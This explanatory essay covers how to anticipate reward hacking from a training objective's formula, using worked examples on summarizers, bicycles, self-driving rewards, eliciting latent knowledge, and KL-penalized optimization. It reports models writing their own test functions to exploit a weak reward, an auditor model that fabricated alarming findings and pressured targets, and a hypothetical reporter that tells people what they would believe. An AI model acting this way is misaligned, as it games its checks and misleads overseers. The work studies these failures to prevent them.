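# Checking Training Objectives for Exploitable Incentives Before Training

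## What is an exploitable incentive, and what would count as predicting one?

A training objective is the formula that a training process maximizes or minimizes as it adjusts a machine-learning model. Designers write it as a stand-in for something harder to express, such as a faithful summary or a working program. Sometimes an unintended strategy, called a shortcut, scores at least as well on the stand-in as the intended strategy. In training by reward, researchers call this reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task.

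*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learned behavior that surprised the researchers who produced it. Some of the surprises were welcome, but many were shortcuts. The paper describes the problem as a gap between what a designer intends and what the formula contains. A cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize visible clutter may score well by hiding things in the wrong cabinets.

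An exploitable incentive is a feature of a training objective that makes a shortcut score at least as well as the intended strategy, or that pushes training toward the shortcut. A feature can do one without the other, and different tools detect each. Unexpected shortcuts are discovered after training, and whether someone could have predicted one from the objective's formula alone depends on which kind of incentive was present.

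### The basic terms

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions, and a reward is the number it receives for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The thermostat receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and its policy determines whether it switches the heater on or off at each temperature. For a language model, the action is usually a whole answer, and the policy gives every possible answer a probability. The optimal policy is the one that scores best on the objective as written, even if the system's designers would strongly object to it.

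A language model can have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and training changes them in small steps. The training program computes the direction of each step, called the gradient, from a small batch of examples or sampled answers. The result therefore depends on the starting parameters and on what happens to be sampled, and the learned behavior can remain far from the optimal policy.

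### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts paired with example answers to copy. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as next-token prediction on such pairs, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training minimizes a loss, the sum of −log π(token | prompt, earlier tokens) over the tokens of the example answer, where π is the probability the model gives. The loss falls as the model gets better at reproducing the examples. It has no separate term for whether an answer is true, so bad habits in the examples count the same as good ones.

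Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on these pairs directly, without a separate model to score answers. The DPO loss depends only on the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model, usually a saved copy of the starting model. The loss falls as this relative probability rises.

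In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a separate scorer assigns each one a reward. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people tend to prefer. For code or mathematics, it can be an automatic checker, such as a set of tests or an answer key. Training maximizes the average reward, often minus a KL penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a reference model. With the penalty, the objective is E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where r is the reward, π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the penalty's weight. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation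 of the group's rewards.

Developers chain these methods together. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, according to Lambert. Several recipes from 2026 use much more reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, then merge them into one. Developers therefore train a model on several objectives, each of which may have its own shortcut.

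### A summarizer that earns a point per keyword

Suppose designers want faithful summaries of news articles. For each article they list eight keywords, and the model gets one point for every keyword in its output. A faithful summary that contains six of the keywords scores 6, while a bare list of all eight scores 8.

*Which strategy scores best?* The list does, by two points. The optimal policy puts all its probability on outputs that contain all eight words. These need not be lists, since a graceful summary that includes every keyword also scores 8. But the incentive is still exploitable, because the formula scores the bad output as highly as the good one. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the comparison has to include it too, since the starting model rarely writes bare lists and the penalty would change the calculation.

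The next training step makes a sampled output more likely if it scores above the average of the samples, and less likely if it scores below. Suppose the model writes four summaries that score 5, 6, 6 and 7. The average is 6, so the step raises the probability of the 7 and lowers that of the 5. None of the four is a bare keyword list, so the step doesn't directly reinforce lists. But if the 7 scored higher because it had a stray keyword added at the end, the step still moves the model a little toward lists. Now suppose the scores are 6, 6, 6 and 8, and the 8 is a bare keyword list. The average is 6.5, which gives the list an advantage of +1.5 and each honest summary an advantage of −0.5. The step therefore makes honest summaries less likely, even though they are as good as before.

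How soon this happens depends on sampling. If the model writes a list once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 outputs contains at least one list about 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6.2%. The formula and its optimum are the same for both group sizes.

A program counts keyword matches in the summary, and that count is the score. The summary also affects what a reader learns, but what the reader learns has no effect on the score. A causal influence diagram shows these relationships by drawing decisions, events and rewards, with arrows for what affects what. It also helps identify ways to affect the score that the designers didn't intend. For example, if the keyword list were in a file that the model could edit, the model could raise its score by rewriting the list.

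That last possibility has a close parallel in code. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems whose prompts mentioned a function, run_tests(), that would evaluate the solution. The prompts never showed the function. A model could write its own version, which a deliberately weak part of the reward would then run.

### Four ways an analysis can turn out

An advance prediction is a claim, derived from the objective, that training will produce a particular failure, made before anyone has observed that failure. An after-the-fact explanation offers the same kind of derivation once the failure is known. The difference matters because a realistic objective has many features, and someone who already knows that answers grew longer can look for the term that favors length. The explanation may well be right, and useful for the next objective, but it does not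 show that the method can find failures that are not yet known. The other two outcomes are errors. A false alarm is a predicted failure that training does not produce, and a miss is a failure that training produces but the analysis did not predict.

A real project similar to the keyword summarizer shows how these get mixed up. In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) blanked out an article's keywords and rewarded a summarizer according to how many of them a second model could fill in after reading the summary. They reasoned that a model trained on this coverage score alone would have no incentive to write good English, because punctuation and pronouns were not among the blanked words, so they added a fluency score. Their argument relies only on the reward formula, and they did not test it, because every experiment included the fluency score.

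The summarizer still learned other shortcuts during training. It repeated itself, left sentences unfinished, and at one point settled on a template, "X talks with Y about the Z", which it filled with names from the article, often inaccurately. Laban and colleagues added a penalty for each shortcut after seeing it, so these count as failures to predict.

It is often harder than this to tell when a prediction was made. Papers usually present the derivation and the experiment together. Unless a recorded forecast or a test on unseen cases shows that the derivation came first, it is safer to treat it as an explanation after the fact.

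*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is an intermediate case. It studies medical answers that an AI judge marks against a checklist, with a weighted sum of the items as the reward. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the roughly one-point shift from a harmless paraphrase. Anyone with these numbers could have predicted that training would go wrong. Training raised the checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on physicians' criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. However, the researchers had picked their edits to mirror what trained models do, so the choice of what to measure depended on training even though the measurement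 itself did not.

The same paper reports a near false alarm. The reward for writing tasks also rose by 18.9 points when the researchers added relevant material that nobody had asked for, yet training on that reward improved the held-out writing score by 16.0. The reason for the improvement is unknown.

### Four strengths of claim

"This objective is exploitable" can mean several things, and they commit the speaker to very different amounts.

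| Claim | In the keyword example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut exists | The list scores 8, the honest summary 6 | A mistake in the arithmetic |
| The shortcut is optimal | No output scores above 8 | An output that scores higher |
| Training moves toward it | Lists gain probability over the run | Runs in which the share of lists stays flat or falls |
| Training reaches it at a stated time or rate | Half of all outputs are lists by step 200 | Runs that get there much earlier, much later or never |

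*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the existence claim. J(π) is the average total reward of a policy π. A proxy reward (the one in the training objective) and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′). This means that the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The definition assumes nothing about the path that training takes. The paper also proves that the definition is very easy to meet, so an analyst who says only that a shortcut exists deserves little credit when a failure follows.

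*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy hackable if optimizing it leads to less true reward than a base policy achieves, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward on the base policy's own behavior. Without that condition, maximizing the exact opposite of the true goal would count as hacking, when the actual fault is a badly chosen proxy. Without the baseline, the definition couldn't distinguish a hacked result from a mediocre one. The keyword count plausibly fits this definition. Among ordinary summaries, more keywords tend to mean more content, and the connection breaks only when the model starts writing lists, which serve readers worse than the summaries it wrote before training.

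One of these claims can be true when another is false. Training can move toward a shortcut that is not optimal, as with the stray keyword, and Skalse and colleagues point out that some known cases of reward hacking were not optimal behavior. Training can also miss a shortcut that exists. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five. A forecast of hacking in all nine would have been wrong in four. A shortcut could still have existed in those four, because the absence of hacking in a training run does not show that there was no shortcut to find.

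Claims about timing are the most demanding. Deng and colleagues predict the onset of exploitation, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the loophole. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to forecast eight unseen training set-ups for a larger one. The forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, against 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. The forecasts come before the target run, but they rely on other training runs as well as analysis of the formula. The formula alone would probably not have been enough, because the onset depended not only on how often the model exploited the loophole before training, but also on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem. More samples could bring the onset forward, which is consistent with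 the arithmetic for the keyword lists.

### What a working fix can prove

Researchers often support a diagnosis by changing the objective and showing that the failure shrinks. This is evidence for the diagnosis, but most such changes alter more than one thing.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames summed scores, which let easy items make up for a missed essential one. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of every item but grouped the items so that a group counted only if all its items held. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, which is evidence against length as the cause. But asking the judge for a single overall score on the ungrouped checklist did at least as well, at 36.7, so the all-or-nothing rule cannot be what mattered, and the paper does not claim that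 it was. The successful versions all avoid scoring each item alone and then adding up the scores.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They had earlier found the same reversal, in which judges with the checklist preferred the trained model and judges without it preferred the original. They distinguished between a checker that wrongly ticks items and a checklist that omits important failures. A stronger checker made fewer of these errors but did not eliminate the reversal, which they attributed to the checklist's omissions. The two rival accounts may both be partly right, since regrouping the items left about two thirds of the loss in place.

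The KL penalty was the least informative fix in this case. A high enough penalty brought the physicians' score back toward its old level, but only because the model had nearly stopped learning. Holding a model close to its starting point will undo almost any failure that training causes, whatever its cause.

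## What can be found by comparing the scores of rival strategies?

Comparing two scores was enough to show that the keyword summarizer's reward was flawed. The same comparison works on any objective whose formula an auditor can evaluate by hand. The auditor lists a few strategies that the designers would welcome and a few that they would hate, calculates each score, and checks whether any hated strategy outscores a welcome one. The auditor doesn't have to train anything or know how training behaves, but the formula has to be complete enough to compute, and somebody has to think of the bad strategy.

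### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. They explained that the reward function rewarded this circling, and Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

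Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal just past the last one. Each move scores −1, except the move into the goal, which scores 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points to each move toward the goal except the last. A rider who goes straight to the goal from the far end makes three moves at +2 and then scores 100, for a total of 106. A rider who repeatedly steps forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point per round trip, instead of losing 2 points as it would without the bonus. After 107 round trips, the second rider is ahead and can keep gaining points indefinitely.

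Most reinforcement learning objectives also discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. The shuttling rider's total is then finite, at (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99, that is about 51, while the direct ride is worth about 103, so the direct ride now scores higher. With γ = 0.999, the shuttle is worth about 501 and the direct ride about 106. An auditor therefore needs the discount factor as well as the reward function to tell whether the bonus makes shuttling the better strategy.

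Randløv and Alstrøm explained the circling after they had seen it, but the calculation is short enough that anyone who had thought of riding in circles could have done it beforehand.

### Bonuses that cancel

An obvious fix is to penalize moves away from the goal. If each one loses 3 points on top of the usual penalty for moving, a round trip scores 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general version. Extra rewards that guide a learner go by the name of shaping rewards. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. For each move from a state s to a state s′, pay a shaping reward of

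F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Every policy that is optimal with this bonus is then also optimal without it, and the other way round.

The reason is easiest to see by adding up the bonuses along a ride through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so the total bonus doesn't depend on the route. Without discounting, the bonuses around a loop add up to zero. With discounting, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks toward zero as the ride goes on, leaving every policy with the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀). Shifting every policy's score by the same amount can't change their order. Klassen points out that this applies to all policies, not only the best one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Without discounting, the potential of the final state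 has to be zero. A time limit that cuts rides short also needs care, because the leftover term then depends on where the rider is when time runs out.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards, other than adding a bonus of the potential form or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. The change may still be harmless in the environment at hand, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of harmless changes for each task. A bonus that lacks the potential form may therefore be exploitable, so the auditor goes back to comparing scores.

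The theorem on potential-based shaping gives one of the few clean guarantees available from analysis alone, but it only relates the shaped reward to the unshaped one. If the unshaped reward already favors the wrong behavior, the shaped reward will too.

### Rewards that score a crash above a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried this sort of audit on 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and drew up eight checks for a reward function. Four reveal a definite flaw: unsafe shaping, an ordering that contradicts human consensus, too much tolerance for risk, and a loophole that trained policies have learned to use. The other four are warnings about missing outcomes, outcomes that the reward counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem. Only the loophole check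 needs a trained policy.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the center of its lane or penalizing it for changing lanes. A penalty on lane changes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 closely, and none kept the shaping separate from the true reward or discussed a guarantee like that of Ng and colleagues.

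Knox and colleagues compared the scores of two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the ten reward functions they studied in detail, nine were specified well enough to compute both scores, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. A designer can easily make this mistake by setting the collision penalty lower than the reward for half a trip's progress.

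The two rewards that passed failed a finer test. Getting the order right does not settle how much risk a reward tolerates, and for that Knox and colleagues borrowed a standard idea from utility theory. Take a bad outcome A, a safe middle outcome B and a good outcome C, and find the probability p of getting C at which the gamble scores the same as the safe option:

G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A),

where G is the total score of a trip. This p is the indifference point.

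Suppose a parked car scores 0, a completed trip 10 and a crash −5. These scores rank the outcomes correctly. But if a car completes a fraction p of its trips and crashes on the rest, its average score is 10p − 5(1 − p), which is higher than the parked car's whenever p is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, where driving and parking score the same, the car crashes twice for every trip it completes. If the route is ten kilometers long and each crash happens halfway, those three trips cover 20 kilometers, so the car crashes once every ten kilometers on average. To make driving score better than parking only when fewer than one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, the designers would have to score a crash at about −100,000.

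Knox and colleagues converted each reward's indifference point into kilometers per collision and compared it with figures for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would outscore parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The figure for drunk teenagers is rough, since the researchers got it by multiplying that age group's collision rate by 37, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards also came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

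A more serious objection is that a huge collision penalty may teach a car that has just begun learning to drive never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Comparing finished trips doesn't reveal this problem because it arises from how the car learns.

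### Why the published cars did not misbehave more

Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published work that used such rewards. The closest example was a racing program by Jaritz and colleagues that kept to the center of the track, as its reward encouraged, even when a better line was available.

Part of the reason is that a reward function ranking a crash above staying parked normally ranks a completed trip above both, so the best policy is still to arrive safely if the car can. The wrong ordering matters for a car that can't yet drive safely and should stay parked.

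Knox and colleagues offer another reason, that designers had probably removed the worst loopholes before publishing. They asked the researchers how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight groups that answered had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a car, looked at what it did, and adjusted the weights, repeating the process as needed. Designers working this way would have changed a reward that made the car drive in circles. Because the published rewards had already been filtered like this, nobody can use them to work out how often a wrong ordering leads to a bad policy.

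The papers also make it hard to trace the causes of the failures that did occur. Most papers with shaped rewards judged their cars by some measure other than the reward, so when a car collided often, a reader could not tell whether the reward had encouraged collisions or the car had not learned to maximize a decent reward. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a trip. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the researchers, and they calculated scores without discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting can change which strategy scores highest, as the shuttling bicycle shows.

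One weakness of trial and error as a substitute for an audit is that it fits the reward to one learning algorithm and to the length of the test runs. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward. If so, the final run can reach a loophole that the shorter runs did not.

### Why almost every reward fails a strict test

Because so many rewards fail on a single pair of trips, an auditor might want proof that a proxy reward ranks no pair of policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy unhackable, but almost none exist.

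Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy along with every policy whose probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

They illustrate hackability with a cleaning robot, and a small change to their example shows why it matters that the theorem covers robots that act with probabilities. The owner wants three rooms cleaned and values each at 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, there are eight possible plans, and the proxy never reverses the true order of any two. A plan that is ahead on the proxy is ahead by at least one point, and the kitchen, which the proxy omits, can make up at most one point. That changes if the robot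 can choose at random whether to clean a room. A plan to clean only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is truly worth 1. A plan to clean the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten is truly worth more, at 1.9, but scores only 0.9 on the proxy.

Something similar happens in general because a policy's average reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. If two linear functions rank any two policies differently, they will also rank some pair differently within any region of policies that has volume, however small.

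The theorem has exceptions. For any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. This covers the list of all deterministic policies (those with no randomness) in a finite environment. Some infinite sets without volume also have such a proxy. However, the proof for finite lists gradually alters the true reward until some pair of policies ties, so it shows that a safe proxy exists but gives no reason to think the designer's own proxy is one. The exceptions also don't cover the set of policies close to optimal or the set close to deterministic, because both have volume. The exception for deterministic policies doesn't normally cover a language model either, because it gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability.

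This makes a pass/fail audit nearly useless, because every imperfect proxy fails, whether it is dangerous or merely imprecise, and the designers already knew theirs was imperfect. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts pairs in which the overlooked policy is excellent but scores badly on the proxy, even when training would probably never find that policy. They note, for example, that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They would like future work to weight each misranked pair by how likely training is to encounter it.

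Nobody can compute such a weight from the formula alone. For now, it seems more sensible to do as Knox and colleagues did, choosing pairs on which people agree strongly and reporting how large the error is. A reward that scores a crash above a parked car is worth fixing, even though every practical reward puts some pair in the wrong order.

### A game for finding the bad strategy

Comparing scores still requires someone to think of the bad strategy. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turns this search into a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training a model, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder then describes the model that training ought to produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad model that it could produce instead. If the builder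 can't show that the breaker's story is implausible or inconsistent, the builder has to make a new proposal.

The breaker needs only one plausible story to win, however unlikely it is. Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that would still work for AI systems far more capable than people, and they thought looking for the worst case on paper would be quicker than waiting for experiments.

The running example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people pick the predictions that look good. But some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the prediction would look just as good. So the builder adds a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the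 reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answers.

The builder hopes for a reporter that translates the predictor's computations into plain answers. The breaker proposes one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In every training scene the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when the tampering is too well hidden for a person to notice, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If the people who label the scenes make a mistake, the reporter that imitates them scores better because it copies the mistake.

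The builder can next propose that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the scenes afterwards. The operator knows about tricks an observer would miss, so a reporter that imitates the observer now scores worse. The breaker answers with a reporter that draws the best conclusions it can from human concepts, including those the operator relied on. This reporter matches the labels again but still misses tampering that depends on physics no human understands. The builder then proposes that AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training may discover things that research could not discover with a similar amount of computing, even with AI doing much of the work.

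The two reporters tie in this game, while Knox and colleagues found orderings that were plainly wrong. A tie is enough for an exploitable incentive, but it doesn't predict what training will produce. Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find, and that the possibility alone is enough to worry them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved the tie formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model labels code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer checks its labels. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on trickier code later. If the training method favors none of the models that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of one that honestly reports its own best guess.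 They also proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every model that remains optimal under all the conditions considered predicts the evaluator.

The theorem about perfect feedback shows only what may happen. Real training methods probably find some solutions more readily than others. Whether they more readily find honesty or imitation depends on the training method, so comparing scores cannot settle the question.

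### Auditors that manufactured alarming findings

A recent case from Anthropic is a good one to try the method on, though its outcome is already known. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first tried two rewards. One scored how concerning the investigation was, with ordinary production models as the targets. The other was an all-or-nothing reward on targets with a hidden behavior planted in their instructions.

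The auditor learned to exploit both rewards during training, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. With the concern score, it ended up pressing its targets for confessions or failing outright. The all-or-nothing reward made it aggressive and manipulative.

If the concern score measures only how alarming the result looks, it will rank the worse strategy higher for every well-behaved target. An honest auditor finds little wrong with such a target and gets a low score, while an auditor that pushes the target until it produces something alarming gets a high one.

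Suppose the all-or-nothing reward gives the auditor 1 for naming the planted behavior and 0 otherwise, and the auditor can establish the behavior in 40% of cases. If it reports that it found nothing in the other cases, it averages 0.40. If it instead presents a guess as a finding and is right one time in ten, it averages 0.46. Because every target has a planted behavior, a false accusation is never penalized.

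If half the targets are harmless and a correct report that there is nothing to find scores 1, the ranking reverses. The honest auditor averages (0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.70, and the bluffer, who always accuses, averages (0.46 + 0)/2 = 0.23.

Rosu and Wang added harmless targets and found them necessary for keeping false alarms low. They also switched from scoring investigations one at a time to having a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. Harmless targets made up half of the training for their best auditor, which scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Their auditor also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms.

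The arithmetic gives a reason to expect the harmless targets to help, but not the paired comparisons. A judge that accepts an unsupported conclusion in one report might also accept it when comparing two reports. Rosu and Wang found that the paired rewards were more robust only after training models with them.

It is harder to say whether anyone would have listed "badger the target until it confesses" as a strategy beforehand. It looks obvious now, but Rosu and Wang, who were studying how to catch misbehaving models, tried both of the flawed rewards first. Either the bad strategy was less obvious then, or running the experiment was easier than arguing about it.

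## What does solving for the optimal policy reveal?

Comparing scores can show that a shortcut beats the intended strategy, but not how often the best policy would use it. When the objective includes a KL penalty, a policy that always takes the shortcut may lose more to the penalty than it gains in reward. The best policy then usually mixes the shortcut with the intended strategy, and an exact formula gives the proportions. According to Lambert, most training on human feedback as of 2026 uses a KL penalty, so the formula applies to much of this training.

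### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and write y for a possible answer. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that the policy π gives, so the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all answers. Now build a new policy. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the number Z that makes the probabilities add up to one:

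π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the only optimal policy, and any other policy scores exactly β·KL(π‖π*) lower. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof for any finite set of answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents the formula for π* as a case of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief, the reward as the evidence and π* as the updated belief. DPO derives its loss from the same formula.

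For any two answers a and b, Z drops out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)]·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

To predict how likely an exploit will be relative to the intended answer, an auditor therefore needs to know how often the starting model gives each one, the difference in their rewards, and β.

### A rare exploit with a higher reward

Suppose the starting model gives the intended answer 99% of the time, for a reward of 1, and an exploit 1% of the time, for a reward of 3. At β = 0.5, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of exp(2/0.5), or about 55, from 1:99 to about 55:99, so the exploit makes up 36% of the optimal policy. Halving β to 0.25 squares the factor to about 2,981 and raises the exploit's share to 97%.

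The next table gives the exploit's optimal share for the same two rewards when the exploit starts out rarer.

| β | Starts at 1 in 100 | Starts at 1 in 10,000 | Starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The optimal policy switches abruptly to the exploit as β falls. An exploit with a starting probability of one in a million is negligible at β = 0.25 but dominates at β = 0.1. Rarity gives weak protection because a tenfold drop in starting probability offsets only 2.3β of extra reward, which is less than a quarter of a point at β = 0.1.

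The formula can also prevent a false alarm. Comparing scores alone flags this exploit at every β, but the optimal policy at β = 1 puts very little probability on it. However, the calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, which it often doesn't.

### Errors with heavy tails

The derivation needs Z to be finite, but Z can be infinite when the reward has no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the proxy reward as true usefulness plus an error, and the outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x, as it does for financial returns. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

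Suppose the starting model gives an answer with a reward above x with probability 1/x³. One answer in a billion scores above 1,000, and those answers average 1,500. A policy that gives them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises the average reward by about 15 points with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that instead gives answers with rewards above a million, once in every 100,000 answers, gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed, raising the average by 15 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

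Kwa and colleagues proved the general version. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If true usefulness is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the starting model, since nearly all their answers are unchanged. Raising β doesn't help, because Z is infinite for every β and the objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues add that other kinds of policies also score well. Training might instead raise the reward, the KL and usefulness together.

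Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper bound, then the optimal policy's usefulness grows without limit as β shrinks. For example, if usefulness and error are both normal with the same variance, half of every point gained on the proxy is a real gain in usefulness. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but more optimization always increases usefulness.

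To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Starling's scores looked roughly normal on the chat model's text, and were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail on random tokens. A search for sequences with unusually high rewards also found nothing dangerous. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by about 0.02.

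The theorem's forecast was conditional, and its condition did not seem to hold for these reward models. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) still describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. Sampling can't completely settle whether the condition holds. In the example above, the damage came from one answer in a billion, which 16,000 samples would almost certainly miss. A reward with a ceiling, such as a count of eight keywords or a pass/fail test, rules out this failure but not the ordinary kind in the table.

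The reassuring half of the theory predicted results less well. Someone who measured light tails and assumed independent errors would have concluded that more optimization never hurts, but experiments had already shown that it can.

### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of reward model overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As they optimized against each proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

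They optimized by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are fitted constants. They chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6, then tested it up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10, and it still held. They made this prediction in advance, but they extrapolated it from measurements rather than deriving it from the objective.

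In the experiments reported in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", a KL penalty did not improve the gold score achieved at a given KL divergence. It only made training converge earlier, much like early stopping.

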